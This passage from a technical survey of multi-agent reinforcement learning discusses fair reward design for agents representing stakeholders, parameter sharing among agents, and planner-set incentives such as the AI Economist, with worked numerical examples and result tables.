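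Difference rewards are still used. *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) applies them to problems with diminishing returns, such as the overlapping playgrounds. Its main derivation covers a single round. Over several rounds, an agent's earlier actions also change the situations in which later comparisons take place, so the sum of the difference rewards is only a substitute for the true objective.

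Other methods avoid calculating individual contributions. *s³* (2026), a study of teams of language models, has eight independent teams attempt the same problem and reinforces everything the members of the better teams wrote. If two teams score 1 and six score 0, each member of a successful team gets a signal of about 1.7 and each member of a failed team gets about −0.6. The signals for anything that all the teams do cancel out. An idle member of a winning team still gets full credit on that problem, and only further comparisons can correct this.

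A learning algorithm that takes every agent's action into account may also learn well from a team reward. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), one such algorithm, MAPPO, performed about equally well with team and individual rewards in the game Space Invaders. However, that comparison used only one run for each kind of reward. MAPPO also did worse than selfish learners on the tasks that Dong and colleagues used.

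None of these methods restores a stakeholder's own interests to its agent's reward. Suppose the team score is the sum of the residents' and developers' returns, and the residents' agent casts the deciding vote for a tower that raises the developers' return by 10 and lowers the residents' by 4. The agent's difference reward is +6, so training would teach it to vote for the tower even though the residents lose.

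### Envy, guilt and a preferred division

An agent can also care about how its reward compares with the others'. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, brought this idea from behavioural economics into Markov games. Their formula has two penalties:

utility = own reward − envy weight × (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt weight × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

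Both averages include all the other agents, but agents that are not ahead count as zero in the first, and agents that are not behind count as zero in the second. In the landowners' game, an owner who defects against a cooperator is ahead by 3, so the defector's utility is 4 − 3 × guilt weight. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the guilt weight reaches 1/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any weights, because both owners get 2 and feel neither envy nor guilt, while an owner who cooperated alone would get a lower payoff and feel some envy.

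Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of agents' rewards, in which older rewards count for less over time, to avoid penalising agents for taking turns in longer games. They tested the method with five agents in versions of the river and orchard games that also let agents fine one another.

Guilt helped in the river game when enough agents had it, because it penalized free-riders immediately. Envy did not help there. In the orchard game, envy helped much more than guilt, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined those who took too many apples. Comparing itself with the others gave the envious agent an early sign of overharvesting, whose damage appears only much later.

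An envy term is risky in a reward for real stakeholders because it can make an agent choose a Pareto-dominated outcome to reduce inequality. For example, with an envy weight of 1, an agent prefers an outcome that gives everyone 2 (utility 2) to one that gives it 3 and another agent 5 (utility 3 − (5 − 3) = 1).

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent aim for a particular division of rewards. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how people prefer to divide resources between themselves and others. The formula represents the division as an angle:

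angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° aims for equal rewards, and one with a target of 90° is purely altruistic. As *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains, the psychological concept also covers competitive people, who want to be as far ahead of others as possible. At 45°, payoffs of 2 each satisfy the target as well as payoffs of 3 each, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium here too.

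McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. An equality score of 1 means every agent received the same reward, and 0 means one agent received all the reward.

| Targets in the population | Orchard return | Orchard equality | River return | River equality |
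|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups of pure altruists earned high total returns but divided them very unequally. Even when every agent is rewarded only for what others collect, some agents still have to collect the apples. In these groups, a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest helped them.

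The researchers conclude that the median agent earns a higher return in varied populations. Their evidence that variety itself helps is limited, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the varied and uniform populations earned similar returns. Varied targets could also be unfair to some stakeholders. Agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, so giving residents' agents 75° and developers' agents 30° would leave the residents' agents with most of the unrewarded work.

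### When the agents are not alike

Both methods treat a difference in reward as a sign that an agent is behaving badly. This fails if some agents can never earn as much as others. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) gives an example with two prisoners, the second of whom always gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, they get 1 and 6 years. If only the second defects, they get 3 and 5. Defecting saves the second prisoner a year and also narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy makes defection more attractive.

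The same thing happened when they trained ten agents in the orchard game. Half of the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a target of equal rewards, the low earners attacked the high earners, which temporarily removed them from the game and reduced the gap.

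Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, and use the rescaled total only for comparison with other agents. They can also give more influential agents a stronger social penalty. A third change lets agents estimate others' results from what nearby agents pass on, instead of observing everyone constantly. With these changes, both low and high earners cooperated more. In a two-player game where taking the other player's coins harms that player, both players learned faster to leave those coins alone.

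Like range normalisation, the rescaling can hide real differences. Suppose low-income residents can gain at most 5 from any plan and developers at most 500. If each group gets 90% of its maximum, they look equal after rescaling, even if the residents' low maximum is the injustice that the plan should address.

### Fairness in the learning step

Later methods change how agents update their policies. The fair altruistic actor-critic of Xu and colleagues has each agent maximise ln V for itself plus α × ln V for each of the others, where V is an agent's expected return. The update uses this weighted advantage for agent i:

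Aᵢ/Vᵢ + α × (sum of Aⱼ/Vⱼ over the other agents)

The joint action in the earlier example adds 3 to one agent's return of 10 and takes 1 from another's return of 2. The first agent's weighted advantage is then 0.3 − 0.5α, so training encourages the action if α is below 0.6 and discourages it above 0.6. When α is 1, all agents train on one fair objective, as in the welfare-function methods described earlier.

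Xu and colleagues tested the method in the river game with seven agents, each with its own network. With α at 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum of rewards. In the group trained on the plain sum, only two agents harvested, and the Gini index of inequality was near 0.8.

The second group was trained to maximise the total, so its low total is a failure of learning, not evidence that the sum is a worse goal. Xu and colleagues attribute the low total to poor credit assignment and suggest testing stronger algorithms for maximising the sum.

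In the main version of the algorithm, an α of 0.7 produced the most apples, while full altruism (an α of 1) did worst on both the total and equality. With α at 0.2, agents were less likely to clean the river. A second version did best at 0.5, but its training was unstable. Xu and colleagues have no proof that either version converges, and they note that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to face real scarcity.

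Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, avoid a fixed compromise between self-interest and the group. Their method, FCGrad, uses gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights to raise an objective fastest. At each update, an agent follows these steps:

1. It calculates one gradient for its own return and another for the group's average return.
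2. If the two gradients do not conflict, it follows a weighted mixture of them.
3. If they conflict, it picks the objective that currently has the lower value and removes the part of that gradient that would harm the other objective.

Suppose an agent's own gradient is (1, 0), the group's is (−1, 1), and the agent is worse off than average. The dot product of the two gradients is −1, and a negative dot product means they conflict. Removing the part of the agent's gradient that opposes the group's leaves (0.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's unchanged.

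Kim and Sycara present a proof that neither objective falls if the steps are small enough, and that each agent's return converges to the group average if conflicts keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen in practice. The first result is only approximate in step 3, because a step that doesn't change an objective to first order can still lower it slightly if the objective is curved.

Refusing to harm either objective can prevent agents from learning to cooperate. In the landowners' game, cooperating more always lowers an agent's own return and raises the average. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the part of each that harms the other objective leaves no update, and agents that start by defecting will never stop. Larger games usually allow some updates that harm neither objective, because an agent can change its behaviour in one situation without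 changing it in another.

The experiments used four random seeds and three games. In Unfair Coins, a coin is worth 1 to whichever agent takes it, but costs the other agent 2 if it is the other's colour, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. In the other two games, some of the four agents start closer to the apples. The table gives the Gini index of the agents' returns (lower is more equal):

| Training method | Unfair Coins | River game | Orchard game |
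|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed mixture of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In the river game, FCGrad also matched the average return of the team reward and gave the worst-off agent more than any other method. Inequity aversion produced slightly more equal results in the orchard game, but with much lower returns. The fixed mixture achieved most of the improvement in equality in the first two games, so handling conflicts separately added less than combining the two objectives. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give the group when there is no conflict. Kim and Sycara used weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the three games.

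Equal returns may not be the right target, and a method that always moves towards equality has already chosen one welfare function over others. Suppose the agents in Unfair Coins collect 16 coins, 15 of them green. If each takes only its own colour, the green agent gets 15 and the red agent gets 1. Each green coin the red agent takes raises its own return by 1 and lowers the green agent's by 3, including the lost coin. If the red agent takes an average of 3.5 green coins, the returns are equal at 4.5 each, but the total falls from 16 to 9. Under the Nash rule, the red agent would take only two green coins, leaving the green agent with 9 and the red agent with 3.

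### Twelve regions with one reward

In the JUSTICE climate model, agents represent regions of the world but earn no reward for their own region's results. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, divide the world into 12 regions. Each year from 2015 to 2300, each region's agent decides how much to cut emissions and how much of its output to invest. All 12 agents receive the same two numbers:

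reward = (1 / rise in global temperature, total global economic output)

Each agent observes its own region's climate damage, the cost of its emission cuts and its net output, but these quantities affect its reward only through the global totals. If a policy costs one region 1 trillion dollars and brings another 1.1 trillion, with no change in temperature, every agent's reward goes up, including the losing region's.

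Biswas and colleagues trained agents on 100 different weightings of temperature and output and kept 22 policies, none of which Pareto-dominated another on those two global measures. They calculated the Gini index of the regions' emissions. A policy that compromised between temperature and output had the most equal emissions on average. In RICE50+, an established model that optimises a single measure of welfare, the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100.

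Measuring inequality after training can only compare the policies that training produced. If two policies give the same temperature and total output but one of them ruins a region, nothing in training favors the other. Equality of emissions is also a limited measure, because it counts every region once, whatever its population, and leaves out who suffers the damage or pays for the cuts. Biswas and colleagues agree that a fair policy would need separate equity objectives that include damage and costs. They also call the shared reward a simplification, since countries are likely to put their own interests first.

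The simplification is defensible if the aim is to find out what the world could achieve by acting together. Negotiators can then use the 22 policies as a benchmark when they discuss how to divide the burden. The case is stronger if regions can compensate one another through enforceable payments, because a larger total could then leave every region better off. The simplification also keeps the number of weightings manageable. A hundred weightings cover two objectives thoroughly, but temperature and 12 separate regional outputs would require 8,192 combinations even with only two settings per objective.

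It cannot be used to predict what regions would do, or to show that they would accept the result, because a real government might leave an agreement that lowers its own output. Biswas and colleagues say the model can easily switch to individual rewards. To find out which regions gain by leaving a shared policy, one could retrain each region in turn, starting from that policy and using its own damage, costs and output, while the others keep to the policy. Calculating every region's return under all 22 policies would take less compute and would at least show which regions lose.

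## Letting similar agents share one policy

A designer can give several agents the same network weights even when each agent has its own reward. Researchers call this parameter sharing, or a shared policy. For example, Kendall Square residents in the same income bracket could share one policy. This can greatly speed up learning, but it can also remove disagreements within a group before anyone counts its votes.

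### Training on pooled experience

Agents with a shared policy feed their own observations into the same network. One round of training has these steps:

1. Every agent acts and records what it observed, what it did and what it earned.
2. For each agent i, the algorithm calculates a gradient gᵢ for raising that agent's return through its own actions.
3. The algorithm averages the gradients, (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n, and moves the weights in that direction.
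4. All the agents continue with the new weights.

Agents that share a policy don't need a team reward. In *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets, agents with a shared policy pool their samples, but each maximises only its own profit.

Ten agents that each take 1,000 steps give a shared network 10,000 examples, whereas ten separate networks would get 1,000 each. This matters most when rewards are rare. If an agent succeeds by luck once in 1,000 attempts, eight agents together can expect a success after about 125 attempts each, and all eight learn from it. Maisonhaute and colleagues found that sharing policy weights improved median results and made results more consistent in a task where two agents had to catch prey together. Sharing also leaves fewer possible policies to search, although *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds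 that this changes the amount of data needed only by a constant factor.

Whether sharing helps depends on whether the agents should behave alike. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared policies in two simple games. The Specialisation Game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the Synchronisation Game rewards them for choosing the same one. A label is an extra input that identifies the agent. The table gives average rewards over ten random seeds:

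| Game | Agents | Separate policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Sixteen agents with separate policies almost never learned to match, while sixteen agents sharing one policy always did. When the agents had to differ, the shared policy did badly, and labels helped only a little.

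### How sharing can change a vote

Suppose 15 agents vote between plans A and B for a town square. Ten represent residents, of whom seven prefer A and three prefer B. Five represent traders, who all prefer B. Each agent gets a reward of 1 if its stakeholder's preferred plan wins and 0 otherwise. With separate policies, each agent learns to vote for the plan its stakeholder prefers, and B wins by 8 to 7.

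Now suppose the ten residents' agents share one policy and all observe the same thing, so each votes for A with the same probability p. The residents' average reward is 0.7 if A wins and 0.3 if B wins, so training on that average raises p until all ten vote for A. A then wins 10 to 5, although most of the 15 stakeholders prefer B.

Leaving each agent with its own reward doesn't prevent this. All ten are equally likely to cast the deciding vote, so their gradients are equal in size. Seven push p up and three push it down, so the average pushes it up. Training doesn't reproduce the group's mix of opinions. A policy that did would vote for A with probability 0.7, and A would win about 38% of the time.

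A label that shows which plan the resident prefers lets the network vote both ways, but only if the rewards also stay separate:

| Reward for residents' agents | Shared policy, no label | Shared policy, preference label | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | A wins 10–5 | B wins 8–7 | B wins 8–7 |
| The residents' average | A wins 10–5 | A wins 10–5 | A wins 10–5 |

With the average reward, even an agent whose resident prefers B earns more when A wins, so it has a reason to vote for A. The label "resident" alone would not help in either case, because all ten share it.

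Sharing a policy therefore combines the members' interests, much like a welfare function. In this example it applies the utilitarian rule within the group, even if the designer chose maximin to combine the groups. The result also depends on reward scale. If the three residents who prefer B each earn 3 when it wins, B is worth 9 to the residents in total and A is worth 7. All ten then vote for B, which wins 15–0 and appears to have unanimous support.

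When agents choose from a continuous range, sharing a policy can produce a compromise instead. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, trained agents to move to the landmark of their own colour without letting them observe their colours. Agents that shared one policy, with no label to tell them apart, all moved to a spot that kept the distances to the landmarks low.

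### Between full sharing and separate networks

Labels are the most common way to let agents with a shared policy behave differently. A large enough network can in principle use them to represent any set of policies, but Christianos and colleagues found that performance fell sharply with as few as three landmark colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours didn't solve the problem, so they attribute it to interference, in which an update that helps one agent undoes what another has learned.

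Tessera and colleagues measured this interference. When the network received both an observation and a label, the agents' gradients tended to point in opposing directions. When it received only the label, the gradients were almost independent and the agents specialised better, but most tasks need observations. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied a related problem, in which one policy has to handle several phases of a task. There too, extra parameters didn't help when the phases needed different behaviour. But the updates for different phases were nearly unrelated rather than opposed, which suggests that learning many behaviours at once is hard even without direct conflict.

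Another option is to group similar agents first and train one policy per group. The method of Christianos and colleagues works as follows:

1. The agents act at random for a short time and record the results.
2. One network turns each agent's identity into a short code. A second network uses the code, along with the agent's observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward.
3. Information about who the agent is can reach the second network only through the code, so agents with similar rewards and observations end up with similar codes.
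4. A standard clustering algorithm groups the codes, and each group trains its own policy.

The table shows total returns in three tasks: the landmark task with 30 agents and five colours, a warehouse where 16 robots deliver shelves of two colours, and a StarCraft battle with ten units of three types. Higher returns are better, and those in the landmark task are always negative.

| Task | Separate | Clustered | Shared | Shared with labels |
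|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | −401 | −372 | −1,438 | −547 |
| Warehouse | 0.3 | 32.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| StarCraft | 72 | 179 | 129 | 168 |

Separate policies did well in the landmark task, where agents receive constant feedback, but failed in the warehouse, where successful deliveries are rare. Clustering did best in both of these tasks and in StarCraft, though its lead over labels in StarCraft was smaller than the variation between runs.

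This method should separate the seven residents from the three if their observations show which plan won, because the same result gives the two groups different rewards. It could still miss a disagreement about something that rarely happens when agents act at random. Christianos and colleagues also warn that it may fail when agents start with similar tasks and diverge later.

*Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) keeps one set of weights for all agents but gives each agent a mask that sets some of the weights to zero. If the shared weights are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, one agent might use (0.8, −0.3, 0) and another (0.8, 0, 0.5). The masks change during training, and a bonus encourages them to differ. The bonus is useful when predators all chase the same prey and ignore another, but it is risky when agents represent people, because it rewards two agents for having different networks even if their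 stakeholders want the same thing. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) reduces the overhead of masking by splitting the shared weights into components and learning how strongly each agent uses each component.

Tessera and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a label identifying the agent and produces that agent's policy, which receives only the observation. This keeps the label and observation separate, and averages each agent's noisy experience before it affects the shared weights. The main drawback is the large number of parameters.

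In a task that required four agents to spread out, the hypernetwork performed as well as separate policies, while ordinary sharing with labels performed poorly. It was the only method with a shared policy network that learned stably when 17 agents controlled the joints of a simulated humanoid. In a navigation task, the agents' codes moved slightly closer together when the agents shared a goal and stayed apart when their goals differed. Across 22 scenarios, the method was competitive with six alternatives.

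How well a hypernetwork works depends on its design, however. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several sharing methods in six environments. It attributes the problems with one method, CASH, to generating new weights at every step, which makes the policy sensitive to small fluctuations in the hypernetwork's output.

Agents can also change groups during training. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that periodically measures how much the agents differ and regroups them. With the same settings throughout, it equalled or beat seven other sharing schemes on every task. It trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing, while separate networks ran at 95%, so sharing can save little computing time. Christianos and colleagues found a much larger saving. In their landmark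 task, clustering almost halved training time with 30 agents, and separate networks were infeasible with 200.

In easy StarCraft battles, the differences Hu and colleagues measured often didn't match the official unit types. In harder battles they did, because the units needed to coordinate more carefully. A role's name may therefore be a poor guide to which agents should share a policy.

These studies mostly judge success by the total or average return, not by each agent's own.

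### A loss that grows exponentially

Sharing a policy can be disastrous even when all the agents want the same thing. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, who developed the sequential updates for separate policies described earlier, give a short proof in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Suppose an even number n of work crews must each choose between the north and south banks of a river. The team earns 1 if the first half of the crews all go to one bank and the second half all go to the other, and 0 otherwise. With separate policies, the crews can always earn 1.

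With one unlabelled policy, every crew goes north with the same probability θ. Each of the two successful arrangements needs n/2 crews to go north and n/2 to go south, so the expected reward is:

2 × θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2) = 2 × [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2)

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest when θ is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best shared policy therefore earns 2 × (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ. That is 0.5 for two crews, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten.

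The loss is so large because only two particular arrangements are acceptable. If any equal split of ten crews were acceptable, random choices would succeed about 25% of the time. Labeling each crew with the half it belongs to would remove the loss, provided the network learned to use the label.

### When a team needs specialists

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, offer a way to predict from the reward formula whether agents need to behave differently. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner aggregator, T, turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer aggregator, U, turns the task scores into the team reward:

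team reward = U(T(efforts on task 1), T(efforts on task 2), …)

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward that agents can achieve with different allocations of effort, minus the best they can achieve if they all use the same allocation.

Two repair crews serve two neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood's score is the largest effort that any one crew makes there, and the team reward is the smaller of the two scores, so the inner aggregator is the maximum and the outer one is the minimum. If both crews spend a share c of their time in the first neighbourhood and the rest in the second, the scores are c and 1 − c, and the reward is at most 0.5. If each crew takes a different neighbourhood, both scores are 1, so the reward is 1 and the heterogeneity gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

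If a neighbourhood's score were instead the crews' average effort, specialising would give each neighbourhood (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as if both crews split their time equally, so there would be no gain from specialising. When each task serves a different stakeholder, the outer aggregator is a welfare function (the minimum, for example, is the maximin rule). The choice of welfare function can therefore affect how much is lost by sharing a policy.

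Amir and colleagues proved more general results based on the curvature of the aggregators. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when the same total is divided less evenly, and Schur-concave if it never falls when the total is divided more evenly. It is strictly Schur-convex or strictly Schur-concave if it always rises in these cases.

- If the inner aggregator is Schur-concave, there is no heterogeneity gain. Averaging the agents' efforts on each task makes their allocations identical, and no task score falls.
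- If the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer one rises with every task score, there is a gain unless every best identical plan puts all the agents on a single task. Concentrating each task's effort in fewer agents raises its score.
- If the task scores always have the same sum and the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, there is no gain. The best plan is to put everything into one task, which identical agents can do.

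As an example of the second result, suppose a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts and the team reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores. Two agents that split their time equally between two tasks give each task a score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, for a reward of 1.41. Every other identical split gives the same reward. Two specialists, who each work on a different task, earn 1 + 1 = 2, which is 0.59 more. If the team reward were the sum of the scores, two agents could also earn 2 by working on the same task, so specialists would have no advantage.

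The researchers then compared separate and shared networks in three simulated games. In the capture game, two agents move towards two goals. In tag, two chasers pursue two escapees. In football, one agent should attack while the other blocks an opponent. The aggregated reward is only part of the total reward in football. The table gives the return with separate networks minus the return with a shared one, so a positive number favours separate networks. Returns are on a different scale in each game.

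| Inner aggregator | Outer aggregator | Capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Maximum | Mean | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Mean | Minimum | 0.01 | 1.68 | – |
| Mean | Mean | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | Minimum | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

As the theory predicts, using an average inside and a minimum outside improves the result in tag but not in the capture game, because a chaser either catches an escapee or doesn't, while an agent in the capture game can be partly close to both goals. The least certain result is the 0.36 in tag, which has a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine runs.

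Under some other rewards, separate networks did slightly worse in the capture game because all the agents had to go to the same goal, which separate networks took longer to learn. In a larger game of tag, with eight chasers and three escapees, separate networks still did better by 1.24 under the reward with the maximum inside and the minimum outside. They did worse by as much as 3.7 under rewards that didn't require agents to specialise.

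Amir and colleagues also had an algorithm adjust the aggregators in the capture game to maximize the gain. It found the combination the theory predicts, a convex inner aggregator and a concave outer one.

The definition of the gain requires agents to make identical allocations, which is stricter than requiring them to share a policy. In a one-step game where two agents each choose one of two tasks, the reported gain is 1 when the maximum is the inner function and the minimum is the outer one, because identical choices always leave a task undone. Two agents that share a random policy would choose different tasks half the time and average a reward of 0.5, as in the proof by Zhong and colleagues.

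Better observations can also remove the need for separate networks. In the capture game, Amir and colleagues gave the agents a sensor that detects nearby agents. As the sensor's range increased, the advantage of separate networks shrank and then disappeared, because agents with the same network could detect each other and head for different goals. If a shared policy fails, a designer might therefore try giving the agents more information before switching to separate networks.

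### Different behaviour and different interests

A team can have a heterogeneity gain even when its agents' interests don't conflict. The two repair crews share a team reward but need to do different things. Conversely, two traders at an auction may compete for the same item, yet both can follow the rule "bid up to what the item is worth to you". Hu and colleagues distinguish objective heterogeneity, a difference in agents' reward functions, from policy heterogeneity, a difference in how they act on their observations.

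| | Same behaviour works | Different behaviour needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same interests** | Agents that must all choose one meeting place | Repair crews with two neighbourhoods to cover |
| **Different interests** | Rival bidders with the same bidding rule | Residents who prefer different plans |

In the top right cell, a bad shared policy makes the team less effective. In the bottom right cell, it may leave some stakeholders unrepresented, and a high team return doesn't rule this out.

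Sharing a policy doesn't make selfish agents cooperate either. In the landowners' game from the previous section, two agents that share a policy but keep their own rewards still learn to defect, because both agents' gradients push the policy towards defection. If they train on their average reward instead, the same network learns to cooperate.

### Testing whether a group is alike enough

The first test compares interests and needs no training if the designer has already written the reward functions. The designer scores the same outcomes with every member's reward function and compares the results. Hu and colleagues average the differences over situations that agents meet during training, and their method can also estimate them from experience when the reward functions are unknown.

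An average distance depends on the scale of each member's rewards, so the designer should normalise them and check whether the members rank outcomes in the same order. The average can also be small despite a serious conflict. For example, two residents may agree about 99 plans out of 100 but disagree completely about the one that would demolish a home. Hu and colleagues' measure also excludes differences in discount factors, so a patient resident and an impatient one can look identical unless the designer compares returns as well as rewards.

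A second test compares behaviour. The designer trains separate policies for a few members, gives them the same observations and measures how far their action probabilities differ. *Graph-SND* (2026) describes a standard measure of this kind:

behavioural distance = average over observations of the distance between the two policies' action distributions

If one policy votes for a park with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the distance for that observation is 0.7. Two networks with identical rewards may learn different policies by chance, so the designer needs a baseline, such as the distance between two policies trained for the same member from different random seeds. The policies can be compared directly only if they accept the same observations and choose from the same actions.

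The most informative test is to train the group with a shared policy and with separate ones, over several seeds, and compare each member's own return. The group's average can rise even when some members lose. In the vote on the town square, sharing raises the residents' average reward from 0.3 to 0.7. The seven residents who prefer A go from 0 to 1, but the three who prefer B go from 1 to 0, as do all five traders, who weren't part of the shared policy. The designer should therefore also check the returns of stakeholders outside the group.

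If the tests leave doubt, using too many groups is safer than using too few. In the warehouse task, Christianos and colleagues found that extra clusters made little difference to the returns, but too few lowered them. For the residents, two policies would be enough, one for the seven who prefer A and one for the three who prefer B.

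## Leaving interests alone and changing the incentives

The altruistic rewards described earlier change the objective of a stakeholder's agent. A designer may want to avoid this, because a developer's agent that is rewarded for residents' welfare no longer shows what a developer would do. The designer can instead leave each agent self-interested and change the incentives it faces. A planner can do this with taxes and subsidies, the agents can sign contracts with one another, or a mediator can take over part of the decision.

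### Two levels of learning

In the landowners' game, each owner does better by building on the flood strip, although both would be better off if neither built. Suppose a planner charges each owner a fee t for building and divides the revenue equally between them. One owner's payoffs become:

| | Neighbour leaves the strip | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the strip** | 3 | 1 + t/2 |
| **Build** | 4 − t/2 | 2 |

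If both build, each pays t and gets t back. Once t is above 2, leaving the strip unbuilt is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. The owners' total return then rises from 4 to 6, though both are as selfish as before.

The planner's task is a two-level problem. At the lower level, the agents learn under the current rules. At the upper level, the planner looks for better ones:

choose the rules that maximise W(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ)

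Here W is a welfare function and Vᵢ is agent i's return after all the agents have adapted to the rules. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and the followers respond.

The same rules may allow several equilibria, so the planner has to make an assumption about which one the agents will reach. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the solution by assuming that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for the planner. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) averages over the equilibria that the agents' learning method produces. Averaging is safer for a designer because a rule that permits cooperation may still leave the agents stuck in mutual defection.

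Training the planner and the agents at the same time is unstable because each changes the problem the other is learning to solve. If the planner raises the fee from 1.9 to 2.1 and measures the total immediately, the agents are still building and the total is still 4, so a good change looks useless. If the planner keeps changing the fee, the agents never have time to learn the right response to any one fee.

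Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, measured how much waiting helps. A language model played both the workers, who chose their hours, and a planner, who revised income tax at the start of each "tax year":

| Steps in a tax year | Total steps | Share of the best achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
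| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

The runs with short years were also shorter overall, but the planner had a similar number of chances to revise the tax, about 39 in the first row and 47 in the fourth, so the number of revisions explains little of the difference. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule, which fits the lack of improvement beyond 128 steps.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, a simulated economy with a learning tax authority. A second paper with the same main title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) revised and extended it.

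Four or ten workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A worker earns between 10 and 30 coins for each house, depending on the worker's skill. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner observes each worker's possessions but not their skills.

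A worker's utility is:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins, L is the labour it has done so far, and η, set at 0.23, controls how quickly extra coins lose value. The reward at each step is the change in utility. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour. For a worker with 100 coins, another 10 add 3.4 to utility, so a house that earns 10 coins is worth building if the worker already has the materials. With a 60% tax and four workers, the builder keeps 4 coins and gets back a quarter of the 6 paid in tax. Those 5.5 coins add only 1.9 to utility, which is less than the 2.1 lost to labour, so the worker stops building.

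The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, and the researchers tried two formulas for welfare. The first averages the workers' utilities, weighting each worker in inverse proportion to their coins. They call this utilitarian, but it favours poorer workers much more than a plain sum does. If utility were just the number of coins, this average would rank outcomes the same way as α-fairness with α = 2.

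The second formula multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income, and equality is a rescaled Gini index that is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Equality is 0.4 and the total is 100, so welfare is 40. If a tax changed these holdings to 15, 15, 15 and 35, the total would fall to 80, but equality would rise to 0.75 and welfare to 60. This formula leaves out labour, so welfare would be the same if the workers had to work twice as hard for the same coins.

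To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues introduced its difficulties gradually:

1. The workers first learn without taxes, while the cost of labour rises slowly. If labour were expensive from the start, a clumsy beginner might learn to do nothing.
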